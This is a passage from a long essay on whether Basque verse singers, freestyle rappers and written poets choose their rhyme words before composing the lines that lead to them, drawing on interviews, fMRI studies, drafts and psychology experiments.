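Since about 1980, verse schools have taken over much of this training. By 2007 the Basque Country had around 90 of them, with about 800 pupils, and 37 of the 38 singers in the 2005 championship had attended one. If teachers tell pupils to think of the end first, singers who tell researchers they compose this way may be repeating the lesson rather than describing what they do.

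The ending-first method is evidently older than the verse schools, even if they have spread it. Agirre left school at 11, worked on a farm and first performed in 1952, long before the schools existed. He learned by listening to other singers and to ordinary conversation, yet he gives the same advice, which is to think of the last part of the stanza and then lead the rest towards it. He adds that having the last two parts ready is better still, though on bad days he has had to begin with neither.

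Lujanbio, who did grow up with a verse school, says she used to decide on her final argument first and pile everything else on top of it, but has moved away from this to some extent. At the 2001 championship she tried to distribute the weight more evenly and finish more softly. She came second, but noticed that the audience clapped less.

### Do Basque singers use formulas?

The Yugoslav epic singers could compose quickly because they had phrases that already fitted the metre. A bertsolari sings at a similar pace, about five seconds a line in an eight-line stanza, and also has to rhyme, so we might expect a similar stock of phrases.

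Basque specialists mostly say that bertsolaris depend little on stock phrases. *Basque Bertsolaritza*, a short discussion of research in the field, contrasts bertsolaris, who make new verses on a topic they heard moments earlier, with singers who retell a familiar story by rearranging lines collected over a career. In *Toward True Diversity in Frame of Reference*, Garzia (2007) argues that the essential skill is fitting any new thought into the usual line lengths, and that having a stock of phrases matters much less. This is plausible for topics such as wind farms, which no traditional phrase would cover.

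But Garzia also gives examples of endings that look reusable. In the final of the 1980 championship, Amuriza had to sing on the theme "my heart aches". He ended one stanza by inviting the audience to hang him there and then if he was lying, and another by asking for his guts to turn to stone if he was wrong. Garzia thinks Amuriza could well have prepared such lines before the championship, because they would suit any tragic subject. If so, he had the endings before he knew the topic, much as an epic singer stores half-lines that already fit.

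In *The Creation of Basque Oral Poetry by Four American Bertsolaris*, Barandiaran (2009) looked for repeated material in 237 stanzas by four Basque singers living in the United States. He found few formulas, though some phrases recurred, such as "where I was born". Forms of the verb "to think" appeared 20 times, and he notes that they are useful for rhyming. So the stored material that Basque improvisers rely on seems to be mainly rhyme words, along with the occasional all-purpose line.

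### Planning for the rhyme or for the punchline

Rhyme is only one reason to decide on the ending first. Another, according to Egaña, is that a stanza makes a stronger impression if it builds up to its best line. A comedian has the same reason to know a joke's punchline in advance, even though the joke doesn't rhyme.

The American singers help separate the two motives because many of their rhymes are very easy. In one stanza, all four rhyming lines end in *-ko*, the Basque future-tense ending. Nearly any verb can take it, so the singer could have waited until the end of each line and still found a rhyme. Still, Barandiaran concludes that these singers work carefully on their last sentence, even when the rhymes are poor. The punchline may explain their care better than the rhyme does. Mendiluze had both motives, and Egaña's account puts the punchline first.

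In the Cretan couplet about the voters, by contrast, the rhyme itself clearly shaped the opening. A singer who just wanted a strong ending could have opened with any remark, so only the need to rhyme with *psifofóri* explains why this one opened with a boat.

### How good the evidence is

Egaña says in *Oral Tradition* that he always asks improvisers from other countries, "be it in Mexico or in Cerdegna" (Sardinia), whether they start from the end, and that they do. This contradicts EKE's *Basic technique*, an introduction to the Basque art, which presents starting from the end as that art's distinctive feature.

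However, these accounts are not all independent. Matas worked with Basque singers to help revive improvisation in Mallorca, so he and Egaña may describe their methods alike because they have exchanged ideas. *The art of bertsolaritza* also describes the mental process of improvising, but Egaña wrote it with Garzia and Sarasua, and EKE quotes the book. The Cretan singers, who mostly learn alone and have no schools, are more valuable as independent sources, as is Agirre.

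Transcripts can't show whether a singer chose the ending first, because a singer might pad the opening either to delay a joke he already has or to fill time while he looks for one. Basque has a word for such padding, *betelana*. Barandiaran quotes an example, a stanza by Martin Goikoetxea from an exchange about baldness. Goikoetxea begins by saying that after hearing the last two verses he can hardly contain himself, and that he too would like to tell the plain truth. He says only at the end that he has plenty of hair but no talent.

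Openings that clearly prepare for the ending, like Mendiluze's, are more informative, but even they don't show when the singer found the last word, since a good improviser can notice where a line of thought is going and finish it well. Barandiaran also found an ending unconnected to anything before it. In a contest about sheep-herding, Goikoetxea sang about the pleasure of meeting and singing, and concluded that it was worth doing for the sake of the Basque language.

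Sykäri accepts that nobody can verify every detail of what goes on in an improviser's mind, because so much of it is automatic. Timing is the hardest detail to verify. A singer can probably report reliably that an ending was ready before the first line, at least after having 15 seconds to prepare it, but is much less likely to be able to say afterwards at which syllable of the first line the second rhyme came to mind.

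Researchers could use the formats that prevent planning to check the singers' accounts without relying on introspection. Judges who did not know the format could compare a bertsolari's endings in stanzas the singer began freely with the same singer's endings in stanzas someone else began. If preparing the ending matters as much as the singers believe, the endings should be noticeably worse when the singer has to start at once on an imposed rhyme.

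## Freestyle rap: what rappers report and what brain scans show

Freestyle is rap that performers make up as they go, usually over a recorded beat. In a freestyle battle, two rappers take turns insulting each other. At the Finnish battles that Sykäri describes, a turn normally lasts between 40 seconds and a minute, and a rapper performs about 16 to 24 lines. The rapper has roughly 2.5 seconds per line, half as long as a Basque singer. The lines are also longer, averaging 12 to 16 syllables, and no chorus repeats them while the rapper thinks.

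Finnish makes the task somewhat easier. Rappers match the vowels of the rhyming syllables and let the consonants differ, so *läppäni*, *ässämmis* and *bäkkäril* all rhyme. Word order is fairly free, which helps rappers put the rhyming word at the end of the line. Most lines rhyme in pairs, and as in Crete, the second line of a pair usually makes the stronger point.

### MC Kajo's two-line cycle

MC Kajo started freestyling in 1999, when he was ten, and won the Finnish championship in 2009, 2011 and 2015. He told Sykäri in 2013 that he had reached the point of paying attention only to his argument lines. While he performs one argument line, he invents the next. He then leads into it with a priming line that rhymes with it, which he makes up as he raps, without conscious effort. At 2.5 seconds a line, the cycle looks like this:

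| Time | What the audience hears | What Kajo is inventing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 seconds | First argument line | Second argument line |
| 2.5 to 5 seconds | Priming line for the second argument | The same priming line, as he says it |
| 5 to 7.5 seconds | Second argument line | Third argument line |

If he chooses the last word of an argument line when he invents the line, he chooses it between 5 and 7.5 seconds before he says it and has to remember it while he raps the priming line. He also likes to pause briefly after an argument so the audience can react, which probably gives him a little extra time to think.

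In the 2015 final, against MC Rivo, Kajo rhymed *estää* ("stop") with *kestää* ("last"). In the priming line he told Rivo, "you can't stop me," which would fit any battle. In the argument line he said that the whole time Rivo was rapping, he had been wondering how long it would last. If Kajo described his method correctly, he thought of the jibe first and put *estää* in the line before it because it rhymed with *kestää*.

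It is less clear when he chooses the rhyme word of a priming line. He chooses it automatically, so he can't report when. He might have picked *estää* before he began the line, or found it only near the end. Choosing late is less risky in a priming line than in an argument line, because a priming line can be about almost anything.

A battle rapper can also prepare while the opponent is performing. Kajo said it was fairly easy to think of several retorts in that time, order them and remember them. When Rivo mocked him as too poor to pay his rent, Kajo began his reply by agreeing that his money would go on rent. Two lines later, he used this as proof that he was the only one there who made a living from rap. He answered another of Rivo's taunts in the next four lines.

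Sykäri notes that long connected passages like these tend to come early in a turn, perhaps because rappers have the most mental capacity to spare at the start. Rappers may also run out of prepared retorts as the turn goes on. Kajo filled the last 12 of his 36 lines with the boasts and insults usual in battles. No rapper told Sykäri that he works out the end of a whole turn before he begins, as the singers in Mallorca do.

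Other Finnish rappers start from the first rhyme word alone, or from two or more rhyme words. Together with Kajo's method, these are the same three orders of composition that Sykäri found in Crete. She thinks even experienced rappers probably use all three in a long turn, as they tire or a quick association comes to them.

Experienced rappers also told her that they can turn this kind of anticipation on or off. They need it in a battle, where they have to deliver surprising punchlines, but elsewhere they may prefer to let the words come. So the same rapper may be constraint-first on one occasion and much less so on another.

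### How far ahead Supernatural looked

The most detailed American account, Pihel's *A Furified Freestyle* (1996), analyses a 254-line freestyle that the Brooklyn rapper Supernatural performed on a New York radio show in the 1990s. Supernatural told *The Source* magazine in 1994 that when he freestyles he is thinking about "the next three lines before the first is even finished".

Sykäri thinks Pihel failed to appreciate this remark. She points to a footnote in which he writes that freestylers "know they must rhyme with a word they have already said". This is misleading for a rapper like Kajo, who chooses the first word of a rhyme to fit the one he plans to say second.

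However, Pihel himself quotes Supernatural's remark, then comments that a rapper must always think a rhyme out ahead of time. In his footnote, he makes the narrower point that rhyme can make improvising easier by giving the next line some direction. That is true of a rapper who starts with only the first rhyme word. Pihel and Sykäri therefore disagree less than her criticism suggests, although he never considers that a rapper might work out the second line of a pair before the first.

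It is also unclear whether Supernatural meant that he had the rhyme words of three lines ready or only a rough idea of what the lines would be about. One passage from his radio performance suggests that his plans were loose. After a line ending in "throwin' facts", he continued "Flippin' styles, even the kids out there sellin' vials". Pihel believes that Supernatural was heading for the word *crack*, which would have half-rhymed with *facts*, but then said *styles* and switched to *vials*, the containers that dealers sell crack in. If so, he kept the subject and replaced the rhyme word. But Pihel inferred this from the lyrics alone, and Supernatural may have had *vials* in mind from the start.

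We learn more from the moments when something unexpected happened. At one point the DJ suddenly changed the music to test Supernatural, who finished his line and rapped about the change in the next one. If he had prepared three lines, he must have dropped or postponed them. Later the record skipped, and he broke off to say so in his ordinary voice. He then went straight back to rapping, rhyming "trippin' out" and "rip" with *skipped*. He can't have planned those rhymes before the record skipped, so in this case he was rhyming with a word he had already said, and he needed almost no time to do it.

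Freestylers keep ready-made rhymes for such moments. DJ Romeo, a rapper from Missouri, advised using words with common endings, such as *prediction* and *persecution*, as often as possible. Pihel lists pairs that many rappers use, including *MC* with *me* and *freestyle* with *wild*.

Supernatural also had favourite phrases. He said "I'll tell you what" eleven times, "it don't make a dif'" five times and "far as I can see" three times. Pihel compares these to the formulas of epic singers, although most of them don't help tell a story, as an epic singer's formula usually does. "Far as I can see" adds nothing to the sense, but it gives the rapper time to think and ends on a sound that is easy to rhyme. Supernatural rhymed it all three times.

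### Few studies of the raps themselves

Researchers have rarely studied what freestylers say. No published experiments seem to time their pauses, count their mistakes or test how they cope with a faster beat. Ackerman (2022), in *What's Different About Improvised Rap?*, knew of a few studies of rappers' brains but none of their language.

Ackerman compared verses that seven expert rappers improvised with verses the same rappers wrote. In the improvised verses, the patterns of sound were smaller and varied less, and the rappers used individual speech sounds in different proportions. Even so, they regularly produced rhymes of three or more syllables. Such long rhymes are unlikely to occur by accident at the end of a line, so the rappers may have chosen these phrases in advance, or they may have had a large memory for rhyming phrases.

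Ackerman's doctoral dissertation, *Language-Based Music* (2022), also compared freestyle with other kinds of text. A sample of improvised rap had 1.38 consonants per vowel, compared with 1.57 in song lyrics and 1.63 in poetry. Syllables with fewer consonants are presumably quicker to say and easier to rhyme, though rappers may just use short, common words when they are in a hurry.

In the dissertation, Ackerman compared a beginner, Ikaanic, with an expert, Harry Mack, over a year, measuring how predictable their words and vowels were and how closely neighbouring words were related in meaning. With only one rapper at each level, any difference could reflect personal style. Larger samples would be hard to find, since Ackerman estimates that only a few dozen people in the world can improvise rhymes fluently.

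Two other studies tested how rappers hear rhymes. In *Auditory rhyme processing in expert freestyle rap lyricists and novices*, Cross and Fujioka (2019) recorded the electrical brain activity of rappers and non-rappers as they listened to nonsense words in groups of three, such as *steek, preek, fleek*. The last word rhymed fully, half-rhymed or did not rhyme. Participants judged either whether they liked the rhyme or whether it was perfect. While waiting for the next word, non-rappers showed a stronger response when their task was to say whether they liked the rhyme than when it was to say whether the rhyme was perfect, which the researchers took as a sign of greater effort. The rappers' responses were the same for both tasks.

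*Psychoacoustic Similarity Judgments in Expert Rappers and Laypersons* (2023) found that improvising rappers also differed from other people in which half-rhymes they accepted. The rappers' judgments more closely followed the features of speech that are easiest to hear. Practice may change which words a rapper counts as rhyming, and so which words they can use to end a line. Neither study asked anyone to produce a rhyme, so they can't show when rappers choose one.

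### Twelve rappers in a scanner

In 2012, Siyuan Liu, Allen Braun and colleagues at the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders published a study of freestyle rap that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures brain activity indirectly, by detecting the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to areas where neurons are more active.

The researchers scanned twelve rappers with at least five years' experience, according to AudiologyOnline's *This is Your Brain on Freestyle Rap* (2012), which reprints the institute's announcement. Each rapper performed twice to the same eight-bar track, once improvising rhyming lyrics and once using lyrics he had memorised. Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Rappers Shed Light on Creativity* reports that the researchers chose these memorised lyrics. If the rappers fitted one line to each bar, as Finnish rappers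 mostly do, they produced about eight lines each time, which would take around 20 seconds at the Finnish pace.

Rappers normally move a lot when they perform, but movement blurs the images, so these had to keep still. Jarrett (2012), in *Rapping in the brain scanner*, notes that they told the researchers afterwards that this had not affected their performance. The scans showed the following differences between improvising and reciting:

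| Brain region | Usual role | Activity while improvising |
|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex (inner surface at the front of the brain) | Motivation of thought and action | Higher, especially on the left |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (upper outer part at the front) | Monitoring and control | Lower, especially on the right |
| Perisylvian areas | Producing language | Higher |
| Amygdala | Emotion | Higher |
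| Cingulate motor areas | Movement | Higher |

The more activity rose in the left medial prefrontal areas, the more it fell in the right dorsolateral prefrontal areas. Liu and colleagues also found that activity in the medial prefrontal areas rose and fell in step with activity in motor regions, the left amygdala, and areas further back on the right side of the brain. They described these regions as a network that links motivation, language, emotion and movement, and suggested that it might correspond to "flow", the state of being completely absorbed in an activity.

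The researchers interpreted their results mainly as a sign that improvising rappers relax their conscious control, which lets ideas and words come more freely. In Live Science's *How Eminem Invents Freestyle Rhymes on the Spot*, Braun said that an athlete who starts to think about how to catch a ball will miss it, and that rappers may likewise have to suspend that kind of attention. Michael Eagle, a co-author who raps as Open Mike Eagle, agreed that even improvisers are not entirely sure where their improvisation comes from.

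This fits Kajo's priming lines, which he says he produces without conscious effort. It fits his argument lines less well, because he says he gives those his full attention. The scans can't separate the two kinds of line because they compare whole stretches of improvising with whole stretches of reciting.

Jarrett objects that the researchers rely on *reverse inference*, which means they inferred the rappers' mental processes from activity in brain regions that other studies had linked to those processes. But most regions take part in many processes. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, for instance, also helps people hold information in mind for a short time. A drop in activity there could mean that the rappers were criticising themselves less, or that they had less to remember.

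Even if the drop in brain activity means that rappers had less to remember while freestyling, they may still keep a rhyme word in mind while they perform the lines before it. The drop is only relative to reciting lyrics someone else chose, which also makes demands on memory, and a single word may be too little to show up in the scan.

The rise in activity in the language areas is also hard to interpret. Jarrett suggests that it probably reflects the search for rhyming words. But Donnay, Rankin and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Substrates of Interactive Musical Improvisation*, found increased activity in perisylvian language areas when jazz musicians took turns improvising, with no words to rhyme. Rappers who improvise also have to find something to say and put it into sentences, so their language areas would probably be more active even if the lyrics did not rhyme.

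*The Neuroscience Lessons of Freestyle Rap*, a commentary in Scientific American, praises the experiment but raises a different objection, that Liu and colleagues write as though creativity were a single thing. Some people reach a creative solution by patiently eliminating alternatives, and some kinds of problem-solving increase dorsolateral activity.

The study may also have recorded a looser kind of improvising than the one Kajo uses in battles. The rappers in the scanner had no opponent to answer and no audience waiting for a punchline. Finnish rappers say that in those conditions they can stop looking ahead and let the words come.

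### Do poets and pianists show the same pattern?

Liu suggested in 2012 that creative work might have a spontaneous phase followed by a revision phase. Freestylers can't revise, so Liu and colleagues studied poets with fMRI and published the results in 2015. *Statistical Properties of Musical Creativity*, a review of research on improvisation and composition, summarises them. Dorsolateral activity fell while the poets composed and recovered while they revised. The medial prefrontal cortex was active in both phases. During composition, dorsolateral activity fell more in expert poets than in novices, but medial activity did not differ significantly between the two groups.

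These results support the view that experts relax their control when they produce a first draft. They provide little evidence about rhyme, because composing and revising each involve many decisions, and a poet could choose a rhyme word during either.

Other kinds of literary work can produce a different pattern. *Mapping the artistic brain* describes an experiment by Howard-Jones and colleagues in which people made up stories. Activity rose in the left middle frontal gyrus, part of the dorsolateral region. The researchers thought this was partly because the participants were keeping more possibilities in mind.

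Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in rappers that an earlier study had found in jazz pianists. In *Neural Substrates of Spontaneous Musical Performance*, Limb and Braun (2008) scanned professional pianists as they improvised and as they played music they knew thoroughly. Improvising increased medial prefrontal activity and reduced dorsolateral prefrontal activity. Braun worked on both studies, so the rap results are not a fully independent confirmation.

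Other groups have had mixed results. *Neural Correlates of Musical Creativity* cites a study by Bengtsson and colleagues in which professional pianists showed dorsolateral activity while improvising. Bengtsson's team thought the pianists were comparing their playing with what had come before, to avoid repeating themselves.

Two more recent studies had different results. In *Children engage neural reward structures for creative musical improvisation*, areas involved in cognitive control were less active when children improvised than when they played a scale up and down. In *Creativity in Music*, 16 jazz pianists played "Days of Wine and Roses" from memory, improvised on its melody, and improvised freely on its chords. When they improvised freely, their brains spent more time in a state that involved the executive control network, the default mode network and language areas. The executive control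 network normally includes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that free improvisers simply switch control off.

*Statistical Properties of Musical Creativity* offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. Pianists who improvise with a fixed set of notes show more dorsolateral activity than those who can play anything, because they must keep the permitted notes in mind.

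Dorsolateral activity fell in Liu's rappers, though this explanation might have led us to expect a rise, since a rhyme restricts a rapper's choice of words much as a fixed set restricts a pianist's choice of notes. Perhaps rhymes come to expert rappers automatically, so they don't need to hold a list of candidates in mind. But the tasks and comparisons vary so much between studies that this is only a guess.

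### Why fMRI can't time the choice of a rhyme

The fMRI signal peaks about five seconds after the neural activity that causes it, and a rapper performs two lines in that time. By the time the signal from choosing a word peaks, the rapper may have performed a priming line and thought of another argument, so the signals from these activities overlap.

Researchers can often separate overlapping signals if they know when each event happened and the gaps between events vary. They can hear when a rapper says a rhyme word, but they don't know when he chose it. Kajo's method and late selection could both produce the same couplet with the same timing.

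The other problem, which a faster scanner would not solve, is that improvising and reciting differ in too many ways. An improviser has to think of something to say, find words for it, fit them to the beat and make them rhyme. Someone reciting does none of this, so the difference between the two scans reflects all four tasks at once.

A better comparison would change only who chooses the couplet's last word. In half of the trials, rappers would improvise a couplet and choose both endings themselves. In the other half, a screen would show them the last word before they started improvising. They would still have to invent the lines, keep to the beat and find a rhyme for the given word. To keep the given words from being unusually difficult, the researchers could take them from couplets the same rapper had improvised in an earlier session.

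This would help to show which brain areas take part in choosing the ending, but not when the choice happens. A simple behavioural experiment might show the timing. A rapper hears a first line and improvises a second that rhymes with it. Sometimes the music stops partway through the second line, and the rapper has to say as quickly as possible which word the line was going to end on.

The researchers would need baselines to interpret the speed of the answer. In some trials, the rapper would see the last word in advance, which would show how quickly someone can name a word already in mind. In others, the rapper would hear another person's unfinished line and supply a rhyming ending, which would show how long it takes to find a rhyme from scratch. Rappers already practise something similar in Bar Pong, a game that Ackerman analysed, in which two players take turns rhyming with a given phrase.

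If the music stops after three syllables, a rapper who has already chosen the ending should answer about as quickly as when the screen showed it, while one who chooses late should take about as long as with the stranger's line. By stopping the music at different points, the researchers could estimate how early in the line rappers usually choose the ending. They would have to interrupt rarely, because rappers who expected the question might start planning their endings to be ready for it.

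Electrical recordings like those of Cross and Fujioka can track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but the muscles used in speaking also produce electrical signals, which can mask the brain's. Researchers could avoid this by leaving a silent bar between the first line and the second. The rapper would then have two or three seconds to plan without moving, and the recording might show whether the brain responds differently when the ending is already on the screen.

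## Poets who choose rhyme words before writing the line

Poets writing on paper can take their time and revise earlier lines, which an improvising rapper can't do. Leaving the rhyme word until last is therefore much less risky for them, because they can rewrite the line if they can't find a rhyme. Even so, some well-known writers report that they chose the rhyme word first, and the rules of one old parlour game require players to do so.

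### Writing to someone else's rhymes

In *bouts-rimés* (French for "rhymed ends"), one person draws up a list of rhyming words and another writes a poem whose lines end with them, in the same order. Dulot, a minor French poet, is traditionally credited with inventing the game. Around 1648 he complained that he had lost three hundred sonnets to thieves. When people were surprised that he had written so many, he explained that he had written only the rhymes.

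Suppose the list is *breeze, elephant, squeeze, pant, scant, please, hope, Pope*. One writer's solution is to make the elephant the subject, which makes several other words easier to fit. A large animal has to *squeeze* between trees, and in a hot country it will *pant*. The trees are sandalwood, so the shade may be *scant* but the scent will *please*. *Pope* is the hardest word to fit because it has little to do with elephants. The writer uses it by having the other animals worship the elephant in the line "Adoring beasts surround their Pope."

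Some of the lines are plainly included for their rhyme words. The poem opens with the elephant "Escaping from the Indian breeze", although a panting animal would surely welcome a breeze. But without the list of rhyme words, the writer would probably never have thought of an elephant as pope.

Players of bouts-rimés must write lines to fit rhyme words they are given, much like the version of the sonnet program Hafez that received all its rhyme words in advance. The game shows that people can write towards fixed endings, but not whether poets do so when they are free to choose their own rhymes.

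### Mayakovsky's stanza for Esenin

The Russian poet Vladimir Mayakovsky described how he chose his rhyme words in the essay "How Are Verses Made?" (1926). His example is the opening of a poem addressed to Sergei Esenin, a fellow poet who had killed himself and left a farewell poem. Mayakovsky wanted to counteract the farewell's effect on readers.

He was on a lecture tour at the time and returned to the subject daily for about three months without finishing a line. He kept only a few ready-made rhymes, as he recalls in the German edition, *Wie man Verse macht* (1960). One pair, *Welt* and *Getränk*, ends the first and third lines of the stanza in German. In Russian, those lines end in *inoi* and *pivnoi*, so he apparently had these two rhyme words before any of the poem.

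Back in Moscow, he walked along swinging his arms and humming a rhythm, which he wrote out in the essay as strings of *ra*. Words then began to emerge from the hum. Usually, he says, the first is either the word that carries the main sense or the word that has to rhyme, and the others depend on it. *'Kak delat' stikhi'*, a scholarly chapter named after the essay, sets out every version of every line:

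| Line | First version with words | Final version | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You have gone ra ra ra ra ra to the other world | You have gone, as they say, to the other world | *inoi* ("other") |
| 2 | Perhaps you are flying ra ra ra ra ra ra | Emptiness. You fly, cutting into the stars | *vrezyvayas'* ("cutting into") |
| 3 | No advance for you, no women, no pub | No advance, no pub | *pivnoi* ("pub") |
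| 4 | Ra ra ra ra ra ra ra sobriety | Sobriety | *trezvost'* ("sobriety") |

Mayakovsky's earliest draft with words already has three of the four rhyme words, and they stay in place. He changed only the middle of the first line. He tried Esenin's nickname, which was too familiar, and then "irrevocably", which he rejected as padding, asking whether anyone had ever died with a return ticket. Esenin's surname was too solemn. He kept "as they say", which lowered the tone and made it clear that he did not believe in an afterlife.

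He finished the third line next, and then the fourth, where he deleted everything before *trezvost'*, leaving only the rhyme word.

The second line still needed a rhyme for *trezvost'*. The obvious one is *rezvost'* ("friskiness"), and he drafted a line ending "I know your friskiness!" He rejected the rhyme because any reader would predict it. He could have made a rhyme easier to find by replacing *trezvost'* or adding another word after it. He refused because his rule was to put the most characteristic word at the end of the line and find a rhyme for it, however hard that was.

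So he kept repeating the sound *rezv* to see what words it brought to mind. He went through *rez*, *rezerv* and several others before he reached *vrezyvayas'*. He was pleased that this was a verb, and a grand one. But *trezvost'* also contains *t* and *st*, which *vrezyvayas'* lacks. To bring those sounds into the line, he replaced its opening, *mozhet byt'* ("perhaps"), with *pustota* ("emptiness").

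Mayakovsky admits that he has simplified his account and that the real process was more intuitive. *'Kak delat' stikhi'* accepts the account as broadly reliable but finds it suspicious that the final second line exactly matches the syllable groups of the original hum, although he says he put that line aside until he had finished the other three. He may have tidied the stages to suit his theory.

The chapter also argues that the rhythm governed the stanza throughout. Each word had to fit the hum, which was only a pattern of syllables and stresses, with no sounds that could rhyme. If that is right, the rhyme words were among the first Mayakovsky settled on, but the rhythm constrained him earlier.

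### What a draft can show

A rhyme word at the end of an otherwise blank line is good evidence that the poet wrote it first. A complete line is much weaker evidence of the order, because the poet may have had the ending in mind before writing any of it. If the poet crossed out one rhyme word and wrote in another, we can see whether the rest of the line changed with it.

Mayakovsky printed "Ra ra ra ra ra ra ra sobriety" in an essay about a poem he had already finished, so the line is a recollection, although it looks like a draft. It would be excellent evidence if it came from a notebook written at the time. The same is true of *rezvost'*, the rhyme word he says he replaced at the last stage.

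His notebooks may not settle the matter either. ArtsJournal (2023) quotes the writer Elsa Triolet, who said he never worked at a table with a pen in his hand, but composed in his head while roaming the streets, talking or flirting, and knew all his poetry by heart. A poet who works this way may write nothing down until the line is complete, so the page would look the same whichever word came first.

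The American songwriter Stephen Sondheim would be a better subject. The Library of Congress holds more than 5,000 items from his collection, including sketches and manuscripts of lyrics. Sondheim said he made lists of rhymes as he worked. If a list survives next to successive drafts of the same lyric, a researcher could check which lines he had already written when he made the list.

### Sondheim's lists and Poe's refrain

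Sondheim described the lists in an interview, WABE's *Stephen Sondheim*. He first works out what he wants to say and how to phrase it. Suppose he has a line that ends in *day*, and he wants the lyric to say "She loves him." He goes through a rhyming dictionary and lists the rhymes for *day* that have some bearing on the situation, and then he uses them. (While explaining this, he noticed that he had just used one himself, in "what you want to say".)

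In his example, he has the first line before he looks for a rhyme, so the list of rhymes can shape only what follows. He finds possible endings for later lines before he has the lines, so that part of the method is constraint-first. He also knows his message before he has the rhyme, as the Basque singer Mendiluze did in his stanza about the pills.

Sondheim regularly used Clement Wood's rhyming dictionary, according to The Third New York (2010), a blog that summarises another of his interviews. Mayakovsky, by contrast, boasted that nobody could find his rhymes in a dictionary. Sondheim was less impressed by unusual rhymes. In Time's *Sondheim on Songwriting*, he says that clever rhyming is easy and that anybody can rhyme *orange*, for instance with "an orange, or a porringer". The trouble with a word like *day*, he says, is that it has so many rhymes and only a few of them will help to make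 the point.

Edgar Allan Poe claimed to have chosen a rhyme for "The Raven" (1845) before he had a story. In *The Philosophy of Composition* (1846), he says he wanted a one-word refrain to close each stanza. It had to be sonorous, so he decided on a long *o* followed by *r*. He then looked for a melancholy word with that sound, and "Nevermore" was the first to occur to him.

By this account, Poe chose the rhyme sound first and the refrain word second. That sound ends four of the six lines in each of the poem's eighteen stanzas, or 72 lines in all. The refrain also shaped the plot. Poe says he needed a reason for someone to keep repeating one word, so he thought of a talking parrot, then decided he preferred a raven. He also says that the first stanza he wrote was the climax, which comes near the end of the poem.

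Critics have good reason to distrust this story. In an online edition of Poe's essay, the editors explain that he wrote it as a lecture to capitalise on the success of "The Raven". They don't think he was completely serious and suggest reading the essay partly as a parody of the reasoning in his detective stories. He was also answering Ralph Waldo Emerson, who had recently argued that poetry comes from inspiration, so it suited him to make his own work sound methodical.

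*An Explication of "The Philosophy of Composition"* raises another problem with Poe's step-by-step method. At the end of his essay, Poe insists that good writing needs an "under-current" of meaning, but he never shows how to produce one.

These objections are strongest against the claim that Poe deduced the whole poem by logic. He may still have thought of the refrain early, since the story makes little sense without it. But anyone who knows the finished poem could work backwards from "Nevermore" to the same explanation, and Poe gives no detail that only the poem's author could have known.

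### Lines bent to a rhyme

Other poets thought rhyme had too much influence on what people wrote. John Milton, who had rhymed skilfully when he was younger, defended the blank verse of *Paradise Lost* in a note he added in 1668. He complained that rhyme had made poets express many things differently, and mostly worse, than they would have without it.

Samuel Butler joked about this practice in his satire *Hudibras*, from the 1660s. He says that people who write in rhyme make "the one verse for the other's sake", and that one line for sense and one for rhyme is enough at a time. The Cretan singer did this by singing about a boat full of oranges to set up the rhyme for an insult to the voters.

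John Dryden approved of rhyme but criticized poets who put words in an unnatural order to get it. In the dedication of his play *The Rival Ladies* (1664), he asks for lines in which each word seems to lead to the next and the rhyme word falls where prose would put it. This standard concerns how the finished line reads, so a poet could meet it by choosing the rhyme word before writing the line or only on reaching its end.

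None of the three says when he chose his rhyme words. Sondheim comes closer to denying that rhyme guides the writing. "Content dictates form" is the first of the three rules that Playbill quotes from his book, and in his account to WABE, he settles the meaning before he opens the dictionary. Hancock's thesis for teachers and students likewise shows how to compose rhymed verse starting from a theme. Neither method rules out a constraint-first strategy, because a writer can start from a theme or a message and still choose the last word of each line before the rest of it.

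### How a rhyme can suggest an idea

Milton complained that a poet who needs a rhyme can't say what he meant to. An equally old reply is that he may find something better to say. Samuel Daniel wrote in *A Defence of Rhyme* (1603) that rhyme gives a good poet "wings to mount" rather than holding him back.

A plausible explanation is that the need for a rhyme changes how the writer searches for words. A writer who searches by meaning for words about death will come up with common associations such as graves, sleep and heaven. If the same writer searches by sound, most of the words will have no connection with death. The writer then has to invent a connection or reject the word, and an invented connection may be a new idea.

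Before Mayakovsky looked for a rhyme, for example, his second line described Esenin only as perhaps flying. Muttering *rezv*, he first came up with *rezvost'*, which he rejected as too predictable. He kept looking and found the image of Esenin cutting into the stars. The first rhyme that occurs to one poet has usually occurred to others, so a writer who accepts it gains little.

In *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis*, the psychologist Catrinel Haught-Tromp (2016) tested whether a restriction can make people's rhymes more creative. The title refers to a children's book that Dr. Seuss wrote with only 50 different words. She asked 64 students to write two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". For half of the rhymes, they had to include a given noun, such as *frog*, *vest* or *harp*. Three judges, who knew neither the hypothesis nor which rhymes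 had a required noun, scored the rhymes for creativity from 1 to 10.

In a second experiment, 48 other students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use those. After Haught-Tromp excluded a few people who had not completed the task properly, the average scores were:

| | Noun from the researcher (59 students) | Noun from the student (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
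| Rhymes with a required noun | 5.18 | 5.13 |
| Rhymes with no required noun | 4.29 | 4.36 |
| No required noun, written first | 3.83 | 4.14 |
| No required noun, written after the others | 4.80 | 4.60 |

A vest is bound to look original in a love poem, so the judges may have been rewarding the odd noun rather than what the students did with it. The last two rows are some evidence against this, because the students who had already worked with required nouns went on to write better rhymes without them. In one of these rhymes, a student apologised by comparing himself unfavourably to "A hippo with no fat". General practice doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since in the first experiment the rhymes with required nouns scored about the same whether students wrote them first or second. But the students may have learned from the nouns that the researcher wanted something odd.

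Haught-Tromp thinks a required noun narrows the search. The writer associates some ideas with the message and others with the noun, and has to find something that belongs to both sets. This resembles David Rubin's experiment with rhymes and categories, except that here the writer produces something new.

Haught-Tromp's experiments are only indirect evidence about rhyme. Students had to rhyme in every condition, so she never compared rhymed with unrhymed writing. They could also put the required noun anywhere. One student given *dog* put it in the middle of a line, "I love you as much as a dog loves his bone", and rhymed *bone* with *phone*. Another used the required noun as a rhyme word, ending the first line with *vest* and rhyming it with *rest*. Haught-Tromp leaves open whether a purely formal restriction, such as having to begin with a certain letter, would help in the same way.

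### Watching poets write

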